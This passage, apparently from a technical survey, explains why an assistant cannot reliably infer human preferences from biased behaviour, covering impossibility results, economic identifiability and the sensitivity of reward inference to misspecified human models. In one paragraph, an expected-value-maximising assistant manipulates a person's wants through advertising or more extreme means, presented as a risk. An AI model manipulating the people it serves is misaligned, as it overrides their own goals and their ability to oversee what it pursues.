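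People also draw the line between bias and preference in different places. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers violate standard decision theory, and some changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So where someone sensibly draws the line contains information about them as well as about the person whose behaviour they are explaining. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe for drawing it and have not found one.

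### How strong is the argument?

NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that the basic impossibility theorem was not new, since the work on corrupted rewards had already proved it. The reviewer also noted that the submitted draft simply assumed that the sensible pair stays complex even for someone who knows the policy, and that the draft put no limit on its constants. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing, raised the score, and called the simplicity argument the paper's main contribution.

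The size of the constant c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program. If c is 10 bits, a degenerate pair could be as little as a thousandth as probable as the simplest pair. If c is 100 bits, the prior could practically rule it out. So the theorem alone doesn't show that an assistant would choose a degenerate pair. That depends on the conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer.

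The conjecture could be wrong, because a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. If people pursue goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program for Ben's policy might contain his true planner and reward function. Turning that program into a degenerate pair would make it slightly longer, so choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. The formal results don't rule this out.

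The best reply is that a sensible pair of goals and planning method has to determine which choices are mistakes, which a program that only generates behaviour can leave out. This extra information makes the pair longer unless there is a short way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is evidence for the conjecture but not proof. It's also possible that the shortest program has many interacting parts and no clean division between goals and planning, in which case someone would have to decide which parts count as what the person wants.

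Another objection is that the same reasoning would seem to make physics impossible, since a "law" that lists every event also fits all the data. Armstrong's later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why this isn't a problem for physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation will ever favour one over the other, but an engineer can use either. Observations also can't change the relative odds of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that maximises one may act very differently from an assistant that maximises the other.

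A reader's comment under the post suggests that an AI might infer, perhaps correctly, that a person who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it. It might equally infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it, since anyone who tried it would behave as though they wanted it.

Simplicity therefore offers limited protection, even if the sensible pair is the shortest. If the two minus signs take 10 bits, the assistant starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the exact opposite of what the person wants, and observing more behaviour won't improve those odds.

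### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The argument adds the planner's complexity to the reward function's, but Armstrong and Mindermann also consider several ways of counting them separately. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a planner that ignores the reward function, because an empty reward function is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that the person wants to do whatever they do. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest can meet the requirement, because it can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

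Counting running time as well as length looks more promising, since a real brain has to decide quickly, but it doesn't penalise the planner that ignores the reward function, which runs Ben's policy only once. It does penalise the pair that rewards Ben for doing what he does. That pair is slow because its planner has to check every action, and each check runs his whole policy again. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this pair becomes fast if its planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then detect that the function rewards following the policy and run the policy directly.

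### Does it matter in practice?

Working algorithms don't search through all possible programs. Most assume something like the Boltzmann planner, and a designer could easily exclude the three degenerate pairs by hand. But other explanations nearly as bad would take their place, and a designer who kept excluding them would end up specifying the sensible answer. A similar problem has already appeared in simulation. When Shah and colleagues' algorithm learned a planner and a reward function together, it predicted an optimal agent's behaviour fairly well, but the reward function was almost useless.

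Another NIPS reviewer doubted the paper's practical importance. The reviewer wrote that inverse reinforcement learning is mostly used to imitate someone who is good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward function. The reviewer also complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any human experiments.

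The point about imitation is fair, but an assistant that should do better than the person needs more than imitation. Christiano (2015) made this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks it only for a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the *easy* problem because the assistant has complete data on the person's behaviour, and he thinks it is wide open.

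Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate that person but not do better. To do better, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of the person's behaviour to discard, and only a model of their mistakes can provide it. He calls this error model "the main affair". Machine learning usually treats more accurate models as better, but that standard doesn't help here because it can't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

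He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that research in cognitive science may eventually show that the question wasn't well defined. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise.

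An assistant can also do harm by acting on a reward function it considers unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that can change what a person pursues, through manipulative advertising or more extreme means. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to the possibility that whatever a manipulated person pursues is what they really want. Serving the person's original wants is worth 5. Getting them to pursue something very easy to provide is worth 10 if the new want is genuine and 4.99 if it isn't. The expected value of manipulation is therefore 5.04, so an assistant that maximises expected value will manipulate the person.

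### Do people already share the missing assumption?

People constantly judge that someone else has made a mistake, and they often agree with each other, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let an assistant infer the rest.

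People's agreement suggests that usable assumptions exist, but an assistant can't easily identify them. Judging mistakes, like using social skills, is easy for people and hard to program. People also agree less in the cases where an assistant would most need agreement, such as the Allais paradox. They miss some of their own biases, and the order of questions can change how they assess their own values. Even when people agree, they can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that we expect others to act more rationally than they actually do, which suggests that one shared assumption is itself biased.

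Asking people about their mistakes doesn't avoid the problem either, because what people say is part of their behaviour. If Ben says "I shouldn't have had the cake", a degenerate pair can explain the remark as easily as it explains why he ordered it. To learn from the remark, the assistant has to assume that such statements usually report real mistakes. That normative assumption is sensible, but it leaves open who should get to make it.

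Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that information about how a person decides could also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence would distinguish them, but an observer would have to know which process in her brain is estimating what, and that takes further assumptions.

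### What economists assume, and what they can then infer

A reward function is *identifiable* if data of a given kind can determine it, however much data that takes. Economists have worked out conditions for this in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who repeatedly choose among a few options with later consequences. Rawat and Rust describe a standard set of assumptions:

- People maximise their expected discounted reward, and any apparent randomness comes from temporary influences that the observer can't see.
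- People have *rational expectations*, meaning that their beliefs about what each action leads to match the real probabilities.
- The observer knows the discount factor γ.
- In every situation, the observer knows the reward of one *anchor action*.

The anchor is needed because behaviour alone gives too few numbers to determine the rewards. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy contains only 20 independent probabilities, since the three in each situation must add up to 1. One anchor per situation supplies the other 10 numbers. The ratios between choice probabilities give the differences in Q between actions, the anchors fix the level of Q, and subtracting the value of the future from Q leaves the immediate rewards. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, the researchers set the reward for quitting the story to zero as the anchor.

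These assumptions rule out most of the biases in advance. Assuming rational expectations rules out Cara's mistake of underrating the salad, and assuming a constant, known γ rules out Ben's bias. Economists can also assume the reward function and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves.

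The anchor is the assumption that behaviour can't check. If it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong. Without anchors, every reward function of the following form fits equally well, where h can assign any number to each situation:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

This formula moves reward from an outcome to the action that leads there. Suppose someone gets a reward of −1 from the effort of swimming and 3 from feeling better the next day, while staying on the sofa gives them 0. With γ close to 1 and β = 1, they swim on 88% of days. Setting h to 3 for feeling better describes a different person, who gets a reward of 2 from swimming itself and doesn't care how they feel the next day, but who also swims on 88% of days. Suppose a new mattress then makes them both feel just as good the next day whether they swim or not. The person who swam to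 feel better will swim on only 27% of days, while the person who enjoys swimming will still swim on 88%.

An extreme case sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust note that this always fits the person's behaviour perfectly. Like the degenerate pair from the lunch table, it assumes that the person wants to do whatever they do, but here the planner is noisy.

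When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, watching people in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences determine the rewards up to a constant. They also report that some predictions about new situations hold for every reward function that fits, so an economist can sometimes answer a question without knowing which one is right. Both results rely on the assumed planner, the model of how people turn their rewards into actions.

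### When the assistant knows the bias exactly

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what an assistant can infer about someone with present bias if it knows the exact form of the bias. In their main example, a person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). This weighting, called *hyperbolic discounting*, makes the person's preferences change as time passes.

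Skalse and Abate imagine a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. At home, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a *naive* one joins and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees this and never joins. With ordinary exponential discounting, where each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same γ, all three would behave optimally.

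Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each planner. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and that the observer knows which planner the person uses, the discount function, β and how the world works. For the naive and sophisticated planners, they prove that the reward functions that remain possible are exactly those whose Q-values, calculated with that planner, differ only by an amount that depends on the situation and not on the action.

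Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour but call for different help from the assistant. The naive person with β = 1 joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. The same behaviour would result if joining were a pleasure worth 1, exercising cost 1, and there were no later benefit. At the gym, the person counts the later benefit of 30 at half its value, so removing it makes exercising worth 15 less to them. Cutting the cost of exercising from 16 to 1 makes it worth 15 more, so the two changes cancel. They don't cancel for an assistant that corrects for present bias, because it counts later rewards almost in full. Under the original reward function, joining and exercising is worth 13, so the assistant should help the person to exercise, whereas under the alternative the best plan is to join but not exercise.

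This problem doesn't arise when a person discounts exponentially. Several reward functions would still fit, but they would all recommend the same behaviour in the environment where the assistant observed the person. When the person has present bias, the assistant has to plan with different weights from the person's, and reward functions that agree under one set of weights can disagree under another. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same biased behaviour but has a different optimal policy, unless the person's weight on the next step equals the assistant's γ.

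By the theorem, such an alternative must exist, but it need not be believable. Few people enjoy paying for a gym membership they don't intend to use, so an assistant could reject that explanation by assuming something about what people usually enjoy. The assistant would need this further normative assumption even though it already knew the person's bias exactly. Skalse and Abate leave the case where the assistant assumes the wrong discount function to other work.

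## How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Nobody has an exact model of how people decide, so a designer needs to know how much harm a nearly right one does. In the lunch example, a small mistake in the model causes only a small error. The assistant's error in estimating the cake's value is 10 × (assumed b − true b), so getting b wrong by 0.01 shifts the estimate by only 0.1.

Researchers disagree about whether small errors in the model of the person usually do this little harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that under certain conditions a small error in that model leads to a small error in the inferred reward function. They take this as a reason to keep improving such models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even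 the smallest error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of the person's actions, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Both theorems can hold because they make different assumptions about what the assistant already knows.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model by the *KL divergence* between the person's true policy π and the assumed policy π̂:

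KL = Σ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π̂(a|s) )

The sum covers every action a available in situation s. The result is 0 if the model's probabilities exactly match the person's, and large if the person often takes actions to which the model assigns very low probability. Hong and colleagues calculate both policies from the true reward function, so the KL reflects only the error in the planner. They then average it over the situations the person actually gets into.

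Ann has no present bias and eats cake at 73.1% of lunches. If an assistant had her true reward function but assumed b = 0.95, it would predict cake at 81.8% of lunches. The KL divergence between these two policies is 0.023.

The main theorem limits the error in the inferred reward function:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The assistant describes the reward function by a list of numbers, such as the value of cake, and picks the numbers that make the observed behaviour most likely. The squared error is the squared distance between those numbers and the true ones, averaged over the data the person might produce. The theorem has two conditions:

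- Only one reward function fits the person's behaviour best.
- Both policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward numbers, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

The proof starts by giving the wrong model the true reward function. With it, the wrong model fits the behaviour worse than the true model does, on average by the KL. The wrong model may fit better with some other reward function, but on average it can never fit better than the true model. So moving from the wrong model's best-fitting reward function to the true one lowers its fit by at most the KL. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least c, moving a distance d lowers the fit by at least (c/2)d². Therefore d² can't exceed (2/c) × KL.

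For a choice between two options at β = 1, the bend is p(1 − p), where p is the share of choices that go to one of them. If we only consider values of cake for which the shares stay between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09. The theorem then limits the squared error for Ann to 0.50. The actual squared error is 0.25, because the assistant estimates u = 10.5 instead of 11.

The bound is linear in the *squared* error, so halving the KL lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 29%.

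Strong log-concavity can fail, although it sounds natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to log-concavity in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the person go up then favours two separate ranges of values, so the curve has a dip in the middle.

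Hong and colleagues also work out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the average KL is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − assumed factor)(1 − true factor))

The theorem's limit on the KL divergence is proportional to the difference between the assumed and true discount factors, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the limit is 500. To reach it, a person would have to keep doing things to which the model assigns almost no probability, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing in this case. The real error may still be small, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

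Even an error that stays proportional can reverse a decision. Suppose cake is worth 10.2 to someone with no present bias, and salad is worth 10. An assistant that assumes b = 0.97 estimates the cake at 9.9 and serves salad every day. The person loses only 0.2 per lunch, and the loss from a single reversed choice can't exceed the error that caused it. But the total loss grows when one estimate settles many choices. If the assistant signs a contract for 250 lunches, the loss is 50. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that some new environments can magnify any small difference between the inferred reward function and the true one, so they bound only the error in the reward function, not the regret of acting on it.

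### Nearly identical behaviour, very different values

The constant c is harmless when a person's choices are fairly evenly split, but it shrinks quickly when they almost always choose the same thing. Consider someone with a nut allergy who chooses between two lunches, one of which contains nuts. At β = 1, the implied difference in value between the lunches is the logit of the probability of choosing the safe one. This difference is 11.5 if the probability is 0.99999, but only 6.9 if it is 0.999.

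Now suppose the person's finger occasionally slips on the ordering screen, which lowers the share from 0.99999 to 0.999. Their behaviour has changed by less than 0.001, but an assistant that treats slips as Boltzmann noise lowers its estimate of the gap by 4.6. If the lunch with nuts comes with a discount worth 9 to the person, the assistant will order it. More data doesn't help, because the slips really happen about once in a thousand lunches and the assistant has the wrong explanation for them.

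The bound still holds in this case, but it is nearly useless. At a share of 0.99999, the bend p(1 − p) is about 0.00001, so the theorem multiplies the KL by 200,000.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the error can be much larger when the conditions fail. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of observations and any assumed model, they construct a person whose policy is as close to the assumed one as you like, in every situation and for every reward function. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is also the one this person is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to the person acting out of character.

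For example, a person might want almost no sugar in their coffee but have a strong attraction to stopping the dispenser at exactly 9.731 grams. The attraction covers such a narrow range of amounts that it rarely affects what they do, even though 9.731 grams is their single most likely amount. If the assistant sees one cup and that cup happens to contain 9.731 grams, the assistant infers that the person likes sweet coffee.

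Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it places the quirk exactly on the observed data. In a typical set of observations, the person would almost never run into the quirk. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset and every possible bias, but it gives little reason to expect such failures in practice. The slipping finger example is more worrying because it doesn't depend on an adversarial construction.

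### Errors in β, the discount factor and the dynamics

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance even though the person's preferences stay the same, and a reward function with very small values is close to its exact opposite. They instead use a measure called STARC, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It first removes differences that can't affect the ranking, then scales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. A value of 0.5 means roughly that the two functions are unrelated, and most pairs are about that far apart.

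An assumed planner is robust to the true planner, up to an error ε, if any reward function that explains the person's policy under the assumed planner is within ε of the person's true reward function. This must hold for every reward function the person might have. The assumed planner must also be able to explain every policy the person might produce, and the assistant's error must be at most ε when the assumed planner is correct.

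With this definition, Skalse and Abate work out which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. It tolerates a bias if and only if the biased person behaves like an unbiased Boltzmann person whose reward function is within ε of the biased person's own. For example, Ben behaves like an unbiased person who values cake at 11. He actually values it at 6, which is less than he values salad, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order and does not tolerate his bias.

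The results for particular settings are more surprising:

| What the assistant gets wrong | Can it still recover the right ranking? |
|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β, by any amount | Yes |
| The discount factor γ, by any amount | Not in general; the distance can be 0.5 or more |
| The effects of the person's actions, by any amount | Not in general; the distance can be 0.5 or more |

The result for β comes from an earlier paper of theirs. Only the product of β and the difference in value affects behaviour, so an assistant that assumes β = 3 when the truth is 1 will estimate every difference in value at a third of its size but still rank everything correctly. This holds only if the assistant infers all the values from the same behaviour. In the lunch example, it already knows that salad is worth 10 to Ann, so with β = 3 and the right b it would estimate her cake at 10.33 instead of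 11. If the restaurant then offered a dish known to be worth 10.5 to her, the assistant would order that instead of the cake, even though she values the cake more.

The discount factor is different. Suppose a person can take an offer or leave it. The offer is worth 1 to them immediately and has no later effects, so at β = 1 they take it 73% of the time. Their discount factor is 0.98, but the assistant assumes 0.99. It looks for reward functions that make the offer worth 1 in total and finds at least two:

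| Reward function | Value at γ = 0.99 (assumed) | Value at γ = 0.98 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now, nothing later | 1 | 1 |
| −197 now, 200 one step later | 1 | −1 |

The assistant can't tell these reward functions apart from the person's behaviour alone. If it settles on the second, that function ranks the offer below doing nothing when evaluated with the person's own discounting. Had the assistant assumed the correct γ of 0.98, every reward function that fitted the behaviour would have given the offer the right value. Even with a smaller error in γ, such as assuming 0.981, it could reach the same wrong answer if the offer had a cost of 1,961 now and a return of 2,000 later. Skalse and Abate prove that something like this can happen in any environment where the person's actions affect what happens next.

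Errors about the dynamics work in a similar way. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person walks on a slippery grid. When they try to go right, they are equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. On the slippery grid, nobody could tell the two apart. An assistant that thinks the grid isn't slippery will see the person keep trying to go right and conclude that they like moving straight right, even if they have the second reward function and dislike it.

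Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. For the Boltzmann model and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, two reward functions can be far apart in STARC distance even when the difference in the behaviour they produce is arbitrarily small. For example, at β = 1, a person who values one option 0.001 more than the other chooses it 50.025% of the time. If they valued it 0.001 less, they would choose it 49.975% of the time, so opposite preferences can produce nearly the same behaviour.

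This is more worrying if the assistant doesn't know β. If β is 1, the person barely cares which option they get, and a wrong guess loses them 0.001 units of reward. If β might be 0.001, the same choices could come from someone who chooses almost at random even though one option is worth a whole unit more to them. STARC ignores the scale of the reward function, so it treats both errors as equally serious.

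### Why the theorems disagree

In Hong and colleagues' theorem, a small error in the discount factor leads to a limited error in the inferred reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate show that the same small error can make the reward function almost worthless. The results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which rules out two reward functions producing the same policy. If two did, the condition would make every action more likely under a reward function halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Skalse and Abate's argument depends on such pairs, like the two explanations of the offer.

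| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well | One, by assumption | Usually many |
| Cases covered | An average over the data this person would produce | Every reward function the person might have |
| Error in the reward function | Distance between its numbers | Difference in how it ranks policies |
| Regret from acting on it | No limit proved | Limited by the STARC distance, in a given environment |

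The previous section showed that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even when the assistant knows the planner. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside as a separate question, while Skalse and Abate's results suggest that it isn't separate. Choosing the wrong one of these reward functions does harm only in new environments if the assistant assumes the right discount factor, but it can also matter in the original environment if the discount factor is slightly wrong.

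However, a requirement that must hold for every possible reward function is very strict. Few offers involve a loss of 197 followed a moment later by a gain of 200, and an assistant that knew this could ignore the second explanation. Suppose it knows that the offer's later benefit is between −10 and 10. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can then shift its estimate by at most 0.1, which is too little to turn a value of 1 into −1. The lunch assistant's errors stay proportional for the same reason. It knows that the salad's later benefit is 10 and is uncertain only about the value of the cake. If it had to infer the later benefit as well, a small error in b could have a large effect.

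Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, and they suggest asking how likely a large error is instead of whether one is possible. They warn that a designer who restricts the reward functions must be sure not to exclude the true one. They think guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult, so developers should examine learned reward functions carefully before using them.

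In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) combine a restricted set of reward functions with observations from several environments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Their algorithm chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The regret of acting on the inferred reward function in any of those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In their tests, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

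Villin and colleagues' main results assume an expert who behaves exactly as the model predicts, including a known level of noise. If the expert doesn't, they find that the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum. This result applies to regret and is closer to Hong and colleagues' answer. It is most useful for people who lose little value through their unexpected mistakes. The guarantee is much weaker for someone like Ben, who regularly gives up a lot of value because of his bias. The learner also has to know how each environment works, which is one of the two things Skalse and Abate found it can't safely get wrong.

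### Tests of gradually worsening models

Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic conclusion on simulated people in three small gridworlds. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3, risking lava on the way, or settle for a nearer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The assistant was given everything except the goal's value, which it had to pick from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed the person was noisily optimal, but the simulated person either underestimated the chance of a move going wrong or discounted the future too heavily.

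As Hong and colleagues made each bias stronger, the error in the inferred value rose gradually. The KL divergence predicted this error better than the size of the bias did. The same misjudgment about slipping caused much more error in one gridworld than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour more there.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The assistant had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and others were still learning to play.

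Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true model of a person. They started with a model of a nearly optimal player and mixed in more and more of that policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model got closer to the policy.

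These tests support the theorem but provide little evidence about the cases that concern Skalse and Abate. In each test, the assistant had to infer a single number, so it couldn't compensate for a wrong discount factor by inferring a large penalty now and a large reward later. In the test with human data, the model also moved straight towards the truth. A researcher who adds a plausible but wrong bias, such as present bias for someone who actually misjudges gravity, might make the model worse while believing it has improved.

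### A bias can help if the assistant knows about it

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with different biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and gave the assistant 64 possible reward functions to choose from. When the assistant knew the exact bias and saw 30 actions, every kind of bias except the one based on loss aversion had some setting that made the person easier to learn from than a rational one.

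This happens because rational people who want different things often behave in the same way. In a simulated driving task, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however strongly its reward function favored speed. A car that planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if its reward function favored speed strongly enough, and otherwise merged. The assistant started with four equally likely reward functions. It typically still gave the right one a probability of about 25% after watching the car that planned seven steps ahead, compared with about 50% after watching the car that planned three.

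Noise can be informative for the same reason. A rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference, but how often a Boltzmann person takes it also shows how much better it is. The nut allergy example shows the weakness of relying on this information, which is only correct if the person's mistakes have exactly the form the assistant assumes.

Chan and colleagues then had the assistant treat every biased person as a Boltzmann planner with β = 10. This did much more damage than the biases had done when the assistant knew about them. In some cases the assistant would have been better off ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its initial guess. In one gridworld, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The assistant concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much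 as the large one.

However, an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness: ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps and discounting the future too heavily. This fits Hong and colleagues' view that improving a model usually helps, at least when the improvement is in the right direction. In all of these simulations, the assistant knew how the environments worked.

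### Too much confidence in the person

Some of the damage that Chan and colleagues found may have come from the high value of β rather than the missing bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β is considerably worse than underestimating it. In simulated gridworlds with 1,000 possible reward functions, an assistant saw five pieces of feedback from a noisy person and then acted on its average estimate of the reward. Its regret increased much more when it assumed a β that was too high than when it assumed one that was too low.

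This happens because a high β makes mistakes very improbable. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options and loses 2 units of value. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 12% under the true reward function. With β = 3, the probability is 0.25%, so one mistake can be enough for the assistant to reject the true reward function. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the assistant assumes. A low β then slows the assistant in reaching a conclusion but doesn't push it towards a wrong one.

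Skalse and Abate's result that an error in β is harmless doesn't contradict this, because their theorem assumes that the assistant knows the person's exact policy and only has to rank options correctly. With five pieces of feedback, β determines how much the assistant trusts each one, which affects what it does next.

Underestimating β can do harm when the assistant chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, the person was much better at comparing two routes than at demonstrating one. An assistant that assumed β = 1 for both kinds of feedback asked for too few comparisons and inferred the reward less accurately as a result.

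The researchers also ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately awkward controls. For demonstrations, fitting β to each person's data from other tasks worked better than using the default of 1. It did no worse than the default for comparisons, which people found easy.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

An assistant can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where a "literal" person acts without considering what the assistant will learn and a "pedagogic" person chooses actions to inform it. They argue that assuming a literal person is safer if the assistant doesn't know which kind it has.

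They first suppose that the assistant assumes a literal person but is actually working with a teacher. The teacher chooses the actions that work best with such an assistant, and could always have acted literally, so the result is at least as good as the assistant expected. They then suppose that the person is literal. The best assistant for that person is, by definition, one that assumes they are literal, so an assistant that looks for hidden messages can only do as well or worse. The first mistake therefore never leads to a worse result than the second. Experiments with human data supported this conclusion. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge a similar concern about their block-building robot.

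### Options the person never considered

Even with the right planner, an assistant can infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. An assistant that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

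Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this error with simulated people who demonstrated routes through four gridworlds. The table gives the average regret compared with an assistant that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| The assistant's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
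| Adds some the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The first two figures are mirror images because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. The last figure is much larger because, in that case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the assistant's list. Suppose someone has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the assistant's list leaves out the worse route and adds several short, safe ones, it will conclude that the person prefers long routes through lava.

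The median regret was 0 in every row because more than half of the cases were mild. A few very bad cases account for most of the average regret of 2.059, and the worst had a regret of 24.7. The experiment covered only 24 cases of each kind, so the exact average means little, but the way the large errors arise is clear. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of listing too many options, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose.

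Most of the option lists were random, but one test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava by never going to the goal. The assistant assumed that the person had considered this route and rejected it. That wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.666, even though the assistant was right about everything else.

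## Can an assistant learn the bias instead of assuming it?

An assistant can infer both a person's bias and their reward function from the same behaviour. It still has to assume something, because for any reward function there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that would produce that behaviour. Most methods assume that the bias belongs to a known family and infer which member fits the person. More ambitious methods learn the whole planner from data, and assume that the person is close to rational or that some of their goals are known.

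### Inferring preferences and biases together

Ann and Ben both eat cake at 73.1% of their lunches. Suppose an assistant starts out thinking that any present-bias factor b between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, and has no prior view of how much either of them enjoys cake. After thousands of lunches it will be sure that u = 10b + 1, but it still won't know b, so cake could be worth anything from 6 to 11. Cake beats the salad only if u is above 10, which requires b to be above 0.9. The assistant gives that a 20% chance and serves salad to both of them. If it had started with a range of 0.85 to 1, its average estimate of u would have been 10.25, and it would have served cake to both. The decision now depends on the starting probabilities, as it previously depended on the fixed bias, although the assistant at least knows that it is uncertain.

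More varied behaviour can settle the matter. Suppose Ann and Ben sometimes order lunch the evening before, when the enjoyment of the cake is delayed too. Both benefits then shrink by the factor b, so

P(cake ordered in advance) = logistic(b(u − 10))

Ann orders cake in advance 73% of the time and Ben 12% of the time. An assistant that sees both kinds of order can work out each person's u and b, because only one pair of values within its starting range fits that person's orders.

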